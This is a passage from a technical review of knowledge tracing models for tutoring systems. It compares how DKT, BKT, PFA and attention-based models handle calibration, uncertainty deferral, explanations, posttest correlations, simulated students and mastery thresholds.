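Researchers found a pattern like the one in the table when they checked DKT in a working K-12 mathematics system. Its estimates were well calibrated for students in the training data, but for new students they were too high at low ability levels and too low at high ones. The researchers suggested choosing training and test students from each ability range, so that both sets would better represent the system's users.

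Some of this pattern can appear even in a perfectly calibrated model if the check groups students by ability instead of by prediction. Suppose half of the students answer 90% of questions correctly, the other half answer 40% correctly, and the model has one answer from each student. The best possible prediction is 0.75 after a correct answer and 0.47 after a wrong one. These predictions are calibrated, since 75% of the students who answered correctly will get the next question right, as will 47% of those who answered wrongly. But one answer isn't enough to tell the two kinds of student apart, so the average prediction is 0.58 for the weaker students, whose true chance is 0.40, and 0.72 for the stronger ones, whose true chance is 0.90.

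This effect alone wouldn't explain why the estimates looked right for the training students. The network may have partly memorised their records, or the new group may have had a different mix of students. Whatever the cause, a tutor using these estimates would overestimate the students who most need help.

The researchers also ran a parameter-recovery study, which tests whether a model can recover known values. They simulated students' answers from patterns in the real data and compared DKT's estimates with the true values. The average difference was about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the correlation was 0.89. The estimates were less certain at ability levels with fewer simulated answers.

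The simulation suggests that DKT can estimate these probabilities accurately when it has enough data of the right kind. But DKT still makes errors for real new students, who may differ from the students in the training data in ways that a simulation leaves out.

### Calibration error on ASSISTments

*Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing*, the September 2026 paper that compared XGBoost with deep models, also measured calibration error. The restricted XGBoost in the table used only information available to DKT.

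| Model | AUC, 2012 data | Calibration error, 2012 data | Calibration error, 2009 data |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, restricted | 0.697 | 0.0006 | 0.0030 |
| XGBoost, all inputs | 0.777 | 0.0023 | 0.0023 |
| DKT | 0.700 | 0.0089 | 0.0102 |
| SAKT | 0.680 | 0.0099 | 0.0234 |
| Logistic regression | 0.756 | 0.0133 | 0.0067 |
| simpleKT | 0.690 | 0.0218 | 0.0131 |
| AKT | 0.690 | 0.0236 | 0.0107 |

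On the 2012 data, the highest AUC is only 14% above the lowest, but the largest calibration error is about 40 times the smallest. DKT and the restricted XGBoost have almost the same AUC, yet DKT's calibration error is about 15 times as large.

All of these errors are small in absolute terms. AKT's predictions were off by an average of 2.4 percentage points, which would rarely change what a tutor does. The models also rank differently on the two datasets, and the researchers didn't tune any of them, so the results don't show that one type of network is always better calibrated.

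A small overall calibration error can hide larger errors for particular skills or students, because the calculation pools them all. Suppose a model predicts 0.70 for two skills, and students get 80% right on one and 60% on the other. If the skills are equally common, the errors cancel and the overall calibration error is zero. Errors for weak and strong students can cancel in the same way. A developer should therefore measure calibration separately for each skill and for students with low past success rates.

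Deep models can be well calibrated on difficult predictions too. Jiang and colleagues checked the band where their simple method, context tree weighting, was most uncertain. Its calibration error there was 0.010 on the NeurIPS data and 0.176 on Algebra 2005. Adding a neural network reduced these errors to 0.006 and 0.026.

### Recalibration and its limits

A developer can often correct a model's probabilities without retraining it. The usual method is Platt scaling, which first converts each prediction p into log-odds, L = ln(p / (1 − p)), and then calculates

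new prediction = σ(a × L + b)

The function σ turns the result back into a probability. The developer chooses a and b to minimise log-loss on answers the model didn't see in training. When a is above 1, the predictions spread out, and when it is between 0 and 1, they move closer together. The number b shifts them all up or down.

For the four groups in the first table, the best values are a = 2.24 and b = −0.50. They change the predictions from 0.45, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.80 to 0.28, 0.49, 0.80 and 0.93. The average error falls from 0.10 to 0.04, but not to zero, because two numbers can't correct four separate errors exactly. AUC stays at 0.81, because any positive a keeps the predictions in the same order.

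*Recovering Stranded Discrimination in Knowledge Tracing* (Yan, Tang and Shimada, 2026) tested Platt scaling on five deep models and four datasets. The researchers trained the models on the earliest answers, fitted the scaling parameters a and b on later ones, and tested on the latest, as a tutoring company would have to. Averaged over the models, log-loss fell from 0.628 to 0.592 on ASSISTments 2009 but by 0.005 or less on the other three datasets. AUC didn't change. After Platt scaling, the calibration error was still 0.050 on ASSISTments 2009 and 0.012 on ASSISTments 2017.

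Platt scaling applies the same correction to every question, so it can't fix a model that is too optimistic about one question and too pessimistic about another. Yan and colleagues added a separate adjustment to the log-odds for each question:

adjustment = (correct answers − expected correct answers) / (1 + sum of p × (1 − p))

The sum covers all the answers to that question in the data reserved for recalibration. Suppose the model predicts 0.70 for each of 40 students and only 20 answer correctly. Those predictions imply 28 correct answers, so the adjustment is −8 / 9.4 = −0.85, which lowers the prediction to 0.50. The adjustment is smaller when there is less evidence. If only two students had answered and one was right, it would be −0.28 and the prediction would be 0.64.

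With these adjustments and a final Platt-style correction, average AUC rose by 0.019 to 0.039 on the four datasets, and log-loss improved on three of them. But calibration error was higher than with Platt scaling alone, at 0.076 versus 0.050 on ASSISTments 2009 and 0.017 versus 0.012 on ASSISTments 2017. A developer who looked at only one of these measures could misjudge whether the correction helped.

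Questions can also become easier or harder over time, for example when answers circulate among students. Most questions have too few student responses to track this. In ASSISTments 2017, a typical question had 48 responses spread over ten periods. Yan and colleagues calculate that its success rate would have to rise from 50% to 92% between two periods before a standard statistical test could detect the change. They estimate that tracking moderate changes would take about 100,000 responses per question.

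No version of Platt scaling turns the probability of a right answer into a probability of mastery, because that conversion depends on the guess and slip rates, which Platt scaling doesn't estimate. A developer could fit the same formula to results on a later test to get the chance of passing that test, which is closer to what a tutor needs.

### How sure the model is

A prediction of 0.50 can reflect good evidence that the student gets half of such questions right, or little evidence about how the student will do. More answers from the student would help only in the second case, but the probability alone doesn't show which case applies.

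Some newer models represent this uncertainty directly. *Uncertainty-aware Knowledge Tracing* (2025) proposes UKT, an attention model that describes each student interaction by a mean and a spread instead of a single list of numbers. *Explainable Knowledge Tracing via Probabilistic Embeddings and Pattern-based Reasoning* (2026) represents what a student knows with beta distributions, curves over the range from 0 to 1. A beta distribution based on 8 successes and 2 failures has a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.12. With 80 successes and 20 failures, the mean stays the same but the standard deviation falls to 0.04.

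A company that already uses DKT would have to replace it to use either design. In *Knowing When to Defer*, Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) used a method that works with existing models. Most of the researchers work at Eedi, a mathematics platform whose multiple-choice questions link each wrong answer to a particular misconception.

Mitton and colleagues' method uses dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it doesn't rely too heavily on any one part. Developers normally turn dropout off after training, but Mitton and colleagues left it on and ran each prediction 100 times, with different parts switched off each time. Results that range from 0.68 to 0.72 and results that range from 0.45 to 0.95 may both average 0.70, but the second prediction is much less certain because it depends more on which parts are active.

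### Passing uncertain cases to a teacher

The Eedi researchers used this spread for selective prediction, in which the system acts on the least uncertain predictions and passes the rest to a person. They trained DKT, SAKT and AKT on 11,994 students and tested them on 1,493 others, using each student's last 100 answers. Without selective prediction, the models correctly predicted whether an answer would be right or wrong about 72% of the time.

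Setting aside the 20% of predictions with the widest spread raised accuracy on the rest by 2.3 to 3.0 percentage points and AUC by 0.019 to 0.024. The models' error rate was 1.45 to 1.60 times as high on the predictions set aside as on the rest.

These figures imply that the models were wrong on about 37% to 40% of the deferred predictions and 25% of the rest, so most of the deferred predictions were right. Deferring 20% of predictions this way caught about 27% to 29% of the errors, whereas deferring a random 20% would have caught 20%. More than 70% of the errors still reached the tutor.

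Mitton and colleagues compared their method with item response theory. Deferring the predictions closest to 0.5 under that model raised AUC by less than 0.005. But they didn't test the simplest alternative, deferring cases where the deep model's own prediction is closest to 0.5. That rule needs one run instead of 100, and if the model is well calibrated, it gives the largest possible gain in accuracy for a given number of deferrals.

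They also found that question difficulty, student ability and similar factors explained at most 23% of the variation in a related measure of the models' uncertainty. They conclude that the rest is information that only the deep model has, but some of it could be noise. They trained each model from only one random starting point, so they couldn't check whether the same model trained from another would be most uncertain in its predictions for the same students.

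The models deferred 16% to 23% of predictions in each of four ability groups, with the lowest rate for the weakest students. Mitton and colleagues consider this fair, because the system doesn't hand struggling students to teachers by default. But the models can predict with high confidence that a student will fail a hard question, and the tutoring system would act on that prediction without review. The researchers say this needs further study before anyone uses the method where a confident prediction of failure could harm a student.

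Deferral could also give teachers a lot of extra work. If 30 students take one of Eedi's five-question quizzes, the model makes 150 predictions and defers 30. At the error rates in the study, the teacher would review those 30 to find 11 or 12 mistakes, and about 30 more would remain among the 120 predictions that weren't deferred. Teachers of older students would have more to review, since the models deferred 22% to 29% of predictions in Years 9 to 11, compared with 15% to 18% in Years 5 to 8.

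A company can limit the work by deferring a fixed share of predictions. Deferring every uncertain prediction would be impractical, because in Jiang and colleagues' data, 75% of predictions on the NeurIPS dataset and 56% on Algebra 2005 fell in the most uncertain band.

Nobody has shown that teachers would do better than the model on the deferred cases. A teacher may have little to add without information beyond the answers the model uses, such as knowing that the student was ill last week. Eedi's *Knowing When to Defer*, a post about the study, suggests that the system could set a diagnostic question instead of alerting the teacher. That seems more practical, because it produces new evidence straight away and takes little of the teacher's time. Eedi has yet to test in classrooms whether deferral helps students learn or reduces teachers' workload.

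### Whether explanations match the model

A teacher who has to review a prediction will want to know the reason for it. *Stable and Faithful Explanations* tested SHAP, a common way of explaining predictions. SHAP gives each of the model's inputs a positive or negative number, and these numbers add up to the difference between the prediction and a reference value.

For one student with a 0.108 predicted chance of success, the largest contributions to the prediction were −1.25 from recent accuracy and −1.22 from past accuracy on the skill. These contributions are in log-odds, so −1.25 would lower a predicted chance of 0.70 to 0.40.

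The researchers applied SHAP to XGBoost, which had 13 inputs. They first tested whether the explanations were stable by training the model 15 times with different groups of students and random settings, ranking the inputs by average importance each time, and comparing the rankings. They also compared two ways of calculating SHAP values. The average rank correlations were between 0.989 and 1, where 1 means identical rankings. This is strong agreement, though the groups of students overlapped.

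A stable explanation can still be wrong about what the model uses. To test this, the researchers removed the highest-ranked inputs, retrained the model and measured how far its AUC fell. If the ranking is right, removing those inputs should lower AUC more than removing the same number at random. They also tried a ranking from permutation importance, which measures how much the predictions worsen when an input's values are shuffled. The table shows AUC on the 2012 data, where the full model scored 0.777.

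| Inputs removed | Top inputs by SHAP | Top inputs by permutation | Random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.733 | 0.733 | 0.767 |
| 3 | 0.715 | 0.711 | 0.757 |
| 5 | 0.647 | 0.668 | 0.750 |
| 7 | 0.632 | 0.586 | 0.708 |
| 9 | 0.568 | 0.568 | 0.688 |

Removing the inputs that SHAP ranked highest always hurt the model's performance more than removing random ones, and the same was true on the 2009 data. SHAP therefore identified inputs that the model used. But permutation importance did about as well, so the result doesn't show that SHAP is the better method.

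An explanation can describe a model accurately and still mislead teachers. The researchers first used the 2009 file with duplicate rows, which leaked answers into the measure of recent accuracy. SHAP ranked recent accuracy first, correctly showing that the model relied on it. Because the researchers had grouped this input with measures of how students space their practice, spacing seemed very important on that dataset. After they removed the duplicates, recent accuracy fell to fifth place, and they withdrew any advice about spaced review based on the earlier result.

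The tests covered average rankings over many students, while a teacher would see the explanation for one student. In another example from the paper, a student had a predicted 0.544 chance of answering correctly. The question's difficulty contributed −0.82 and the student's record on the skill contributed +0.36. A teacher who saw only the prediction might think the student was struggling with the skill, when it was low mainly because the question was hard. The explanation would be useful here, but the researchers didn't check whether explanations for individual students are stable or match what the model used.

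They didn't test explanations of deep models either. They tried to compare such explanations with SHAP's rankings, but gave up because the two had only five broad themes in common. SAKT and AKT do produce attention weights for earlier answers, but researchers disagree about whether such weights explain a prediction. A developer could remove the highest-weighted answers from a student's record and see whether the prediction changes more than it does after removing the same number at random. The numbers should match because an unusually short record might itself change the prediction.

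## Checks against posttests and simulated students

To check whether a model's estimates match what students have learned, researchers either give students a separate test after practice or simulate students whose knowledge they can look up at any moment. Tests of calibration and explanations don't show this, because they compare the model's output with answers given inside the tutor or with the model's own workings.

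### Averaging predictions into a knowledge estimate

A posttest produces one score per student for each skill, while DKT and DKVMN produce a stream of predictions about individual questions. Scruggs, Baker and McLaren (2019), in *Extending Deep Knowledge Tracing*, turned the stream into a single number by averaging it:

knowledge estimate = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

Here n is the number of questions the student answered on the skill, and each p is the model's predicted chance of a correct answer to one of them. If the predictions for five questions are 0.30, 0.45, 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90, the estimate is 0.60.

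The students were 598 sixth-graders at five schools in the northeastern United States. Over six days, they worked through 36 or 48 decimal problems, each with several parts, making 70,552 attempts in total on four skills. They then took a 43-question posttest. Scruggs and colleagues trained each model on the practice data and correlated its estimates with the posttest scores. They used the version of DKT with Yeung and Yeung's penalties for estimates that move the wrong way or jump suddenly. For BKT and PFA, they tried both the average estimate and the usual final estimate.

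| Estimate | Ordering decimals | Number line | Completing sequences | Adding decimals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DKT, averaged | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| DKVMN, averaged | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| PFA, averaged | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| BKT, averaged | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| BKT, final | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| PFA, final | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

The deep models' estimates clearly reflect some of what students learned from the practice. DKT's estimates have a correlation of 0.71 with students' scores on ordering decimals, which means they account for half of the variation in those scores, but they account for only 12% of the variation in scores on completing sequences.

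Part of that drop comes from the test, which had 22 questions on ordering and four on sequences. Luck affects a score more when there are fewer questions. If the ordering questions had a reliability of 0.90, where 1 means luck has no effect, four questions of the same quality would have a reliability of 0.62. That would lower a correlation of 0.71 to about 0.59. The rest of the fall to 0.34 must have some other cause.

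When Scruggs and colleagues averaged PFA's predictions in the same way, PFA did about as well as DKT, with no significant difference on any of the four skills. DKVMN significantly beat averaged PFA by 0.03 on ordering and 0.07 on addition. The posttest results therefore give some support to a deep model, but very little to the idea that only a deep model could predict posttest scores this well.

Scruggs and colleagues concluded that BKT may be nearing the end of its use as a primary model, but much of BKT's deficit comes from comparing its final estimate with DKT's average. On ordering decimals, BKT trailed DKT by 0.27 using its final estimate and by 0.06 using its average. On adding decimals, BKT's final estimate did as well as DKT.

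### What the average captures

An average of the estimates over the whole of practice predicts a later test better than the latest estimate does, even though it includes the period before a student had learned anything. Scruggs and colleagues suggest that the final estimates were too extreme. For three of the four skills, nearly all of them were close to 0 or 1, while few students got every posttest question right or every one wrong. An average still reflects how hard the student found it to reach the final estimate.

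As they point out, that can't be the whole explanation. On ordering decimals, no student had a final estimate above 0.95 or below 0.05, yet averaging still raised the correlations sharply. The average may also mostly measure a student's general ability. *Module 4*, a set of course notes on deep knowledge tracing, cites Ding and Larson (2019), who showed that much of what DKT learns is the student's overall ability. Strong students do well in practice and on the test, so a model could predict posttest scores without detecting when anyone learned anything.

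This matters to a tutor because the average changes slowly. In the example with five predictions, the latest is 0.90 and the average is 0.60. If every later prediction were also 0.90, the average would take ten more questions to reach 0.80. A teacher summarizing the term might prefer the average, but a tutor deciding whether to set another exercise needs to know the student's current state. A tutor would therefore not normally act on the estimates that did well against the posttest.

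DKVMN also keeps internal estimates for the concepts it discovers. In an unpublished attempt reported in *Module 4*, these estimates predicted a posttest less well than averaged predictions did. According to the notes, researchers rarely compare deep models' skill estimates with posttests, mainly because most large datasets don't include them.

The 2019 study also did not test the models on new students. Each model trained on the same practice records it then used to estimate the students' knowledge, so only the posttest was new to it. A working tutor has to make estimates for students it has never seen, and in the K-12 system described earlier, DKT's probabilities were much less accurate for new students.

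### Why a correlation can't place a cutoff

Suppose five students finish practice with estimates of 0.90, 0.92, 0.94, 0.96 and 0.98, and then score 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70% on the posttest. The correlation is 1 because the scores rise in a straight line with the estimates. But a tutor with a threshold of 0.95 would advance the last two students, who scored only 60% and 70%. If every score were 25 points higher, the correlation would still be 1, and the same threshold might be sensible.

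A correlation also includes students at every level of knowledge. A model can easily separate students who know almost nothing from those who know nearly everything, and doing so raises the correlation a lot. But the tutor's difficult decisions concern students near the threshold, and the model may give them all similar estimates.

To check a threshold, a researcher has to look at the students who reached it. If 200 students finish with estimates between 0.93 and 0.97, for example, the researcher can compare their posttest pass rate with that of the students just below. Assigning students at random to different thresholds and measuring what they remember later is a better check. Matayoshi, Cosyn and colleagues compared two thresholds this way in *Using a Randomized Experiment to Compare Mastery Learning Thresholds*, after an earlier study of how the choice of threshold related to forgetting.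 Scruggs and colleagues couldn't have done this with their data, because the students all worked through a fixed set of problems and no model decided when they should stop.

### The follow-up with a learning game

In 2023, most of the same team repeated the analysis with Decimal Point, a game in which students solve decimal problems across 24 mini-games. *How Well do Contemporary Knowledge Tracing Algorithms Predict the Knowledge Carried out* (Baker, Scruggs and colleagues) used records of 500 middle-school students, with 68,033 attempts and a 37-question posttest. It compared ten algorithms, most of them both with and without averaging.

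The table shows a selection. The first five columns of numbers give rank correlations with posttest scores; these correlations depend only on the order of the students. The last column gives the root mean squared error, which is the typical size of the gap between estimate and score on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged here over the five skills. "Bucket" problems ask students to sort decimals into those above and below a given number.

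| Estimate | Addition | Bucket | Number line | Sequence | Sorting | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic Knowledge Tracing, averaged | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Elo across skills, averaged | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| DKVMN, averaged | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| PFA, final | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| Share of first attempts correct | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
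| DKT, averaged | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| BKT, final | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.26 | 0.55 | 0.36 |

Logistic Knowledge Tracing, a regression that accounts for each question's difficulty and gives more weight to recent answers, performed best overall. DKVMN and a version of the Elo rating system that combines evidence from all the skills were tied close behind.

On four of the five skills, the share of questions that a student got right at the first attempt correlated with the posttest more strongly than DKT's estimates did. The 2019 study had no such baseline, so we don't know how a simple success rate would have compared with DKT's 0.71 there. Baker and colleagues suggest that DKT had too little data. This fits the benchmark results, where logistic regression outperformed DKT on one platform until there were about a million answers. A tutoring system with a few hundred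 students also has too little data.

Averaging also helped less than before, and it lowered PFA's correlations on every skill. In 2019 it had nearly doubled them on two skills and more than doubled them on the other two. The data broke the assumptions of the usual statistical tests, so the authors reported only descriptive figures and don't treat any of these differences as statistically established.

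PFA's row shows that a good correlation can accompany large errors in real data. Its final estimates ranked students better than DKT's on all five skills, but its average error was the worst of the seven. Nearly all of its final estimates were above 0.99 or below 0.01, so a tutor would make almost the same decisions with a mastery threshold of 0.50, 0.80 or 0.95. Its error on sequences was 0.56, which is worse than estimating 0.50 for every student, since that estimate can never be wrong by more than 0.50.

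Models with similar overall error can differ in how often they are badly wrong. On the bucket problems, a version of item response theory and the unaveraged Elo model had almost the same error, 0.44 and 0.45. The item response theory model was often moderately wrong but seldom very wrong, while the Elo model was more often either close or far off. Baker and colleagues argue that the item response theory model may be safer, because a tutor makes its worst decisions when an estimate is completely wrong.

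Some of the error comes from the posttest. It had only two number-line questions, so a student could score only 0%, 50% or 100% on that skill. If a student's true chance of answering each question correctly was 75%, their score would differ from that chance by at least 25 percentage points.

The students in the game studies also took a pretest and a delayed posttest, neither of which Baker and colleagues used. Another team could use the pretest to check whether a model detects learning or just identifies students who were already good at decimals, and the delayed posttest to check whether its estimates are still accurate after a break. The data are public, so neither check would require recruiting new students.

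### Tests after a delay

*UNVaMP* (Cook, Zerouali and colleagues, 2026) did look at delayed tests. It presents a deep model that describes a student's ability on each skill by a mean and a spread, with a penalty on sudden changes. The researchers all work at Amplify, a company that sells school curricula. One of their four datasets came from an experiment in which 478 adults studied statistics by filling in missing words, then took a test two minutes, one day or three days later.

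Cook and colleagues compared the model's average prediction with the share of correct answers at each delay. Adding inputs such as the time since the last answer brought the two closer on the delayed tests. The same inputs slightly lowered the AUC over all answers, from 0.810 to 0.803 in the version with a light penalty. A developer choosing by AUC would have picked the model without these inputs, which was worse at accounting for forgetting.

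The test is limited because an average can be right while the predictions for individual students are wrong. The dataset is also small for a deep model, and a logistic regression with hand-built features for memory and spacing predicted better (AUC 0.858) than the best version of the network (0.837). Ordinary tutoring logs contain few deliberate delays like these, so a network trained on them might not learn to use elapsed time in the same way.

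Some researchers have gone further and trained models to predict results on a later test. Teachers usually avoid reusing homework problems in an exam, but most knowledge tracing models treat exam and homework questions alike. One team therefore trained a transformer, the type of attention network behind SAINT, to predict students' answers on end-of-unit tests from their work on the unit's assignments. *Predicting Students’ Future Success* has the same goal but uses a smaller model, which combines item response theory with clickstream data, the log of students' actions on a platform. These predictions are much closer to what a school wants to know, but they cover only how a student is likely to do at the end of the unit. A tutoring system would need a separate check that the model can identify when to stop practice on one skill halfway through.

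A posttest samples only part of what a student knows, so a model that disagrees with it isn't always wrong. In 2008, researchers in Massachusetts compared a student model with the state mathematics test by checking how well each predicted students' state test scores in later years. The model predicted those scores as well as the test did. The same comparison would be a demanding and fair check of a deep model, and it needs only scores that schools already collect.

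### Simulating the moment of learning

A simulation can show the exact question at which a student learned a skill, which no posttest can do. The software randomly sets whether each student starts out knowing the skill, whether each question teaches it, and whether each answer involves a guess or a slip. The researcher can then look up when each student learned the skill and count how many questions passed before a model marked it as mastered.

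Even a perfect model will usually detect mastery late, because it has to allow for the chance that the student is guessing. In the BKT example from the start, a wrong answer left P(know) at 0.22. If the student learned the skill right after that mistake, the tutor would still need three correct answers to take the estimate past 0.95, so it would set at least three questions that the student didn't need.

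A small error in the parameters can add to the delay while hardly changing the predictions. If the tutor used a guess rate of 0.30 when the true rate was 0.20, the same three correct answers would raise P(know) only to 0.94, and the student would have to answer a fourth question. The predicted chance of getting that question right would be 0.86 instead of 0.89, which adds about 0.002 to the expected log-loss. A researcher working with real data would see only this increase in log-loss and would probably ignore it, but one extra question per skill is a noticeable amount of work over a course with 69 skills.

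Researchers have also used simulated data to find the mastery threshold that brings the declared moment of mastery closest to the true one. The best threshold ranged from 0.90 to 0.97, depending on the skill. These values are best only for detecting when a student reaches mastery, because this kind of simulation doesn't account for the possibility that practising a little longer may make the next skill easier.

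### How much practice each model would give

*Going Online* (Zhang and Maclellan, 2021) tested DKT by using it to direct simulated students' practice. The 30 students were programs that learn to solve fraction problems from worked examples and feedback. Unlike students simulated from a formula, they do the arithmetic themselves and make mistakes when they have learned a faulty rule. Their answers therefore aren't generated by BKT or DKT, which makes the comparison between the two models fairer.

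The tutor had three types of problems, with 80 of each, covering 14 skills. It kept assigning problems until its model estimated that the student had mastered every skill involved. The table shows roughly how many problems of each type it assigned.

| Rule for stopping | Adding, different denominators | Adding, same denominator | Multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set every problem | 80 | 80 | 80 |
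| Three correct in a row | 17 | 10 | 9 |
| BKT, hand-picked parameters | 11 | 6 | 6 |
| BKT, parameters from human data | 14 | 6 | 9 |
| DKT | 78 | under 3 | under 3 |

DKT kept students adding fractions with different denominators almost until the problems ran out. Each problem has eight steps, and the tutor checked DKT's predictions between problems, when the student's next step would be the first. A student can't correctly enter the final denominator at that point, so DKT correctly predicted a near-zero chance of success on that skill. The tutor treated this as a lack of mastery and set another problem. When the student actually reached the final step, the prediction jumped to a more realistic level.

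The fault lies in how the tutor used DKT as much as in DKT itself. A developer could address it by reading each estimate at the step where the skill applies, or by retraining the network with the modified loss function that Zhang and colleagues later proposed for multi-step problems. AUC on the students' actual next steps would never have revealed the fault, because DKT was predicting those steps in the usual way.

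To compare the rules, Zhang and Maclellan calculated an efficiency score, which is the student's estimated chance of success at the end of practice divided by the number of practice opportunities. BKT scored between 0.08 and 0.17, depending on the parameters and the type of problem, and the three-in-a-row rule scored between 0.06 and 0.12. DKT scored lowest on problems with different denominators (0.01) and highest on the other two types (about 0.30).

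The high scores reflect a weakness in the measure, which divides by the amount of practice and so rewards a tutor for stopping early. A student who stops after one question with a 40% chance of success scores 0.40, while one who stops after five questions with a 95% chance scores 0.19. Most teachers would prefer the second result. DKT's students did fewer than three problems of these types and ended with only moderate estimated success, so a developer should look at the amount of practice and final performance separately.

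On that view, BKT also stopped practice a little early. The simulated students' success at the end, estimated with parameters fitted to them, was 73% for the final denominator when the denominators differed, and 86% for the numerator. They often slipped on that denominator even after long practice, so a longer session might not have raised the 73% by much.

The simulation may have been most useful for revealing a bug. In an earlier trial for *Investigating Knowledge Tracing Models using Simulated Students*, Zhang and MacLellan noticed that BKT was marking skills as mastered while students still made many errors. The code was updating every skill in a problem type whenever a student completed any one step. Participants in a university summer school had used the same code for two years without anyone noticing the bug. The figures in the table come from the corrected version.

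### When the simulated students obey the model

A simulation that uses BKT to generate its students will favour BKT. BKT's assumptions are true of those students by construction, so no other model can beat it on average if it has the right parameters. If DKT lost such a comparison, the result would show how much accuracy DKT loses by having to learn from data what BKT already assumes, but not which model suits real children.

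Cook and colleagues' simulation has this limitation. They generated answers from 10,000 students with fixed abilities on five skills, using the same formula their model uses to convert ability into a chance of success, and they gave the model the true difficulty of every question. After 250 answers per student, it recovered the abilities about as accurately as a standard statistical fit of that formula. This shows that the network can recover abilities when the formula is right and students don't learn, much like the parameter-recovery study of DKT described earlier. Cook and colleagues say that changing knowledge needs further analysis.

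The simulated students fit all of the model's assumptions, so a failure on them is more informative than a success. Over the first answers, the model's uncertainty estimate fell faster than its actual error, so it may have been overconfident early on. Developers have good reason to expect the same problem with real students, who fit the assumptions less well. This matters because tutors often make decisions after only a handful of answers.

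Success with simulated students may not carry over to real ones. Kostanian and Beklaryan recovered forgetting rates almost perfectly from simulated students, but found that the rates fitted to real logs mostly reflected how hard each topic was.

Doroudi and colleagues recommend testing a tutor on several sets of simulated students who learn in different ways. This shows how much the tutor's success depends on how students learn, though it can't show which set is closest to real children. In one set of simulations by Doroudi and Brunskill, summarised by Zhang and MacLellan, the tutor's model was based on wrong assumptions about how students learn. It classified almost all of the students as having mastered the skill, but the weaker ones still tended to score lower on the posttest.

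## How estimates become decisions to advance a student

The tutor in those simulations let weaker students move on too early because it applied a fixed threshold to estimates that were too high for them. Every tutor that uses knowledge tracing needs a stopping rule to decide, from the model's latest estimate, whether to set another question or move on. The same rule can lead to very different amounts of practice with different models, even if they predict answers equally well.

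### Similar errors, different amounts of practice

The usual rule stops practice when P(know) passes 0.95, so it works only with models that have a P(know). Rollinson and Brunskill designed a rule for any model that predicts the next answer. It stops practice when one more answer would probably barely change the prediction. The software calculates what the prediction would become after a correct answer and after a wrong one. It then adds the probabilities of whichever answers would change the prediction by less than 0.01, and stops practice if the total is above 0.95.

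In the BKT example at the start, a student who answers everything correctly passes a P(know) of 0.95 after two questions. Rollinson and Brunskill's rule would stop practice after four. After three correct answers, the model still predicts an 11% chance of a wrong answer, which would lower the prediction by almost 0.04. After four, neither a right nor a wrong answer would change it by as much as 0.01. The rule can also stop practice for a student who keeps failing, if the model no longer predicts that practice will help, whereas a plain mastery threshold would keep that student practising indefinitely.

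To compare models, Rollinson and Brunskill calculated how many questions a new student could expect under each one. If the rule says to stop, the number is 0. Otherwise it is

expected questions = 1 + p × (expected questions after a correct answer) + (1 − p) × (expected questions after a wrong answer)

where p is the model's predicted chance of a correct answer. The software works through the possible sequences of answers, up to 100 questions long, and ignores extremely unlikely ones.

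When trained on records from 3,292 algebra students covering 505 skills, BKT, PFA and the Additive Factors Model had similar root mean squared errors, between 0.353 and 0.374. But the stopping rule ended practice before the first question on 6% of skills with BKT, 26% with PFA and 59% with the Additive Factors Model.

The Additive Factors Model ignores whether a student's answers were right, so its predictions change slowly. PFA's predictions also changed slowly on some skills. For a skill on compound inequalities, 25 correct answers in a row raised PFA's prediction by only about 0.1, or 0.004 per answer, so the rule ended practice at once. With BKT, expected practice on the same skill was 11.4 questions. On a skill about plotting points, PFA's predictions changed enough to keep practice going for an expected 20.7 questions, while BKT's levelled off sooner and practice ended after an expected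 7.0 questions.

The rule partly causes these differences, because it can't distinguish a student who has stopped learning from a model that hardly responds to answers. The expected numbers also come from each model's own predictions, so they don't show which amount of practice is right. Still, a developer who chose among these models by prediction error would not have known how differently they would behave in a tutor.

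None of the three is a deep model. Tschiatschek, Knobelsdorf and Singla (2022), in *Equity and Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*, tested a related rule with DKT on simulated students. Their tutor chose the skill whose practice would most raise the average predicted chance of success, and stopped when the predictions changed by less than 0.001. Slow learners ended up knowing 8.3% of the skills and fast learners 10%, because the tutor kept setting the same skill. The network seemed to have learned that answers improve over time, but not that students have to practise a skill to improve at it. The researchers used the software's default settings, so a better-trained network might have done better. But DKT's AUC did not reveal the problem, since it was about the same as the AUC of the BKT models in the study.

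### The same threshold with six models

A developer who replaces BKT with a deep model may keep the old threshold. *One Mastery Threshold Does Not Fit All Knowledge Tracing Models*, by Meng, Zhang and Lin, examines the effect of doing so. They trained BKT, PFA, DKT, SAKT, AKT and SAINT on four datasets and applied 12 thresholds from 0.50 to 0.99. The datasets were ASSISTments 2009, Korean test preparation (EdNet), an Australian university course on databases (DBE-KT22) and Taiwanese school mathematics (Junyi Academy).

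The table shows advancement coverage at a threshold of 0.80, meaning the share of student-skill sequences that ever reach that threshold. Each sequence consists of one student's answers on one skill.

| Model | ASSISTments 2009 | EdNet | DBE-KT22 | Junyi Academy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BKT | 88.9% | 57.3% | 66.7% | 98.6% |
| PFA | 33.2% | 4.5% | 56.0% | 57.0% |
| DKT | 11.3% | under 1% | 100% | 4.7% |
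| SAKT | 11.4% | 2.8% | 100% | 4.9% |
| AKT | 12.7% | under 1% | 100% | 4.8% |
| SAINT | 6.9% | 0.3% | 100% | 6.1% |

On ASSISTments, a tutor that switched from BKT to DKT and kept the threshold at 0.80 would advance students in about one sequence in nine, instead of in nearly all of them. On the database course, the threshold would no longer hold any students back after the same switch.

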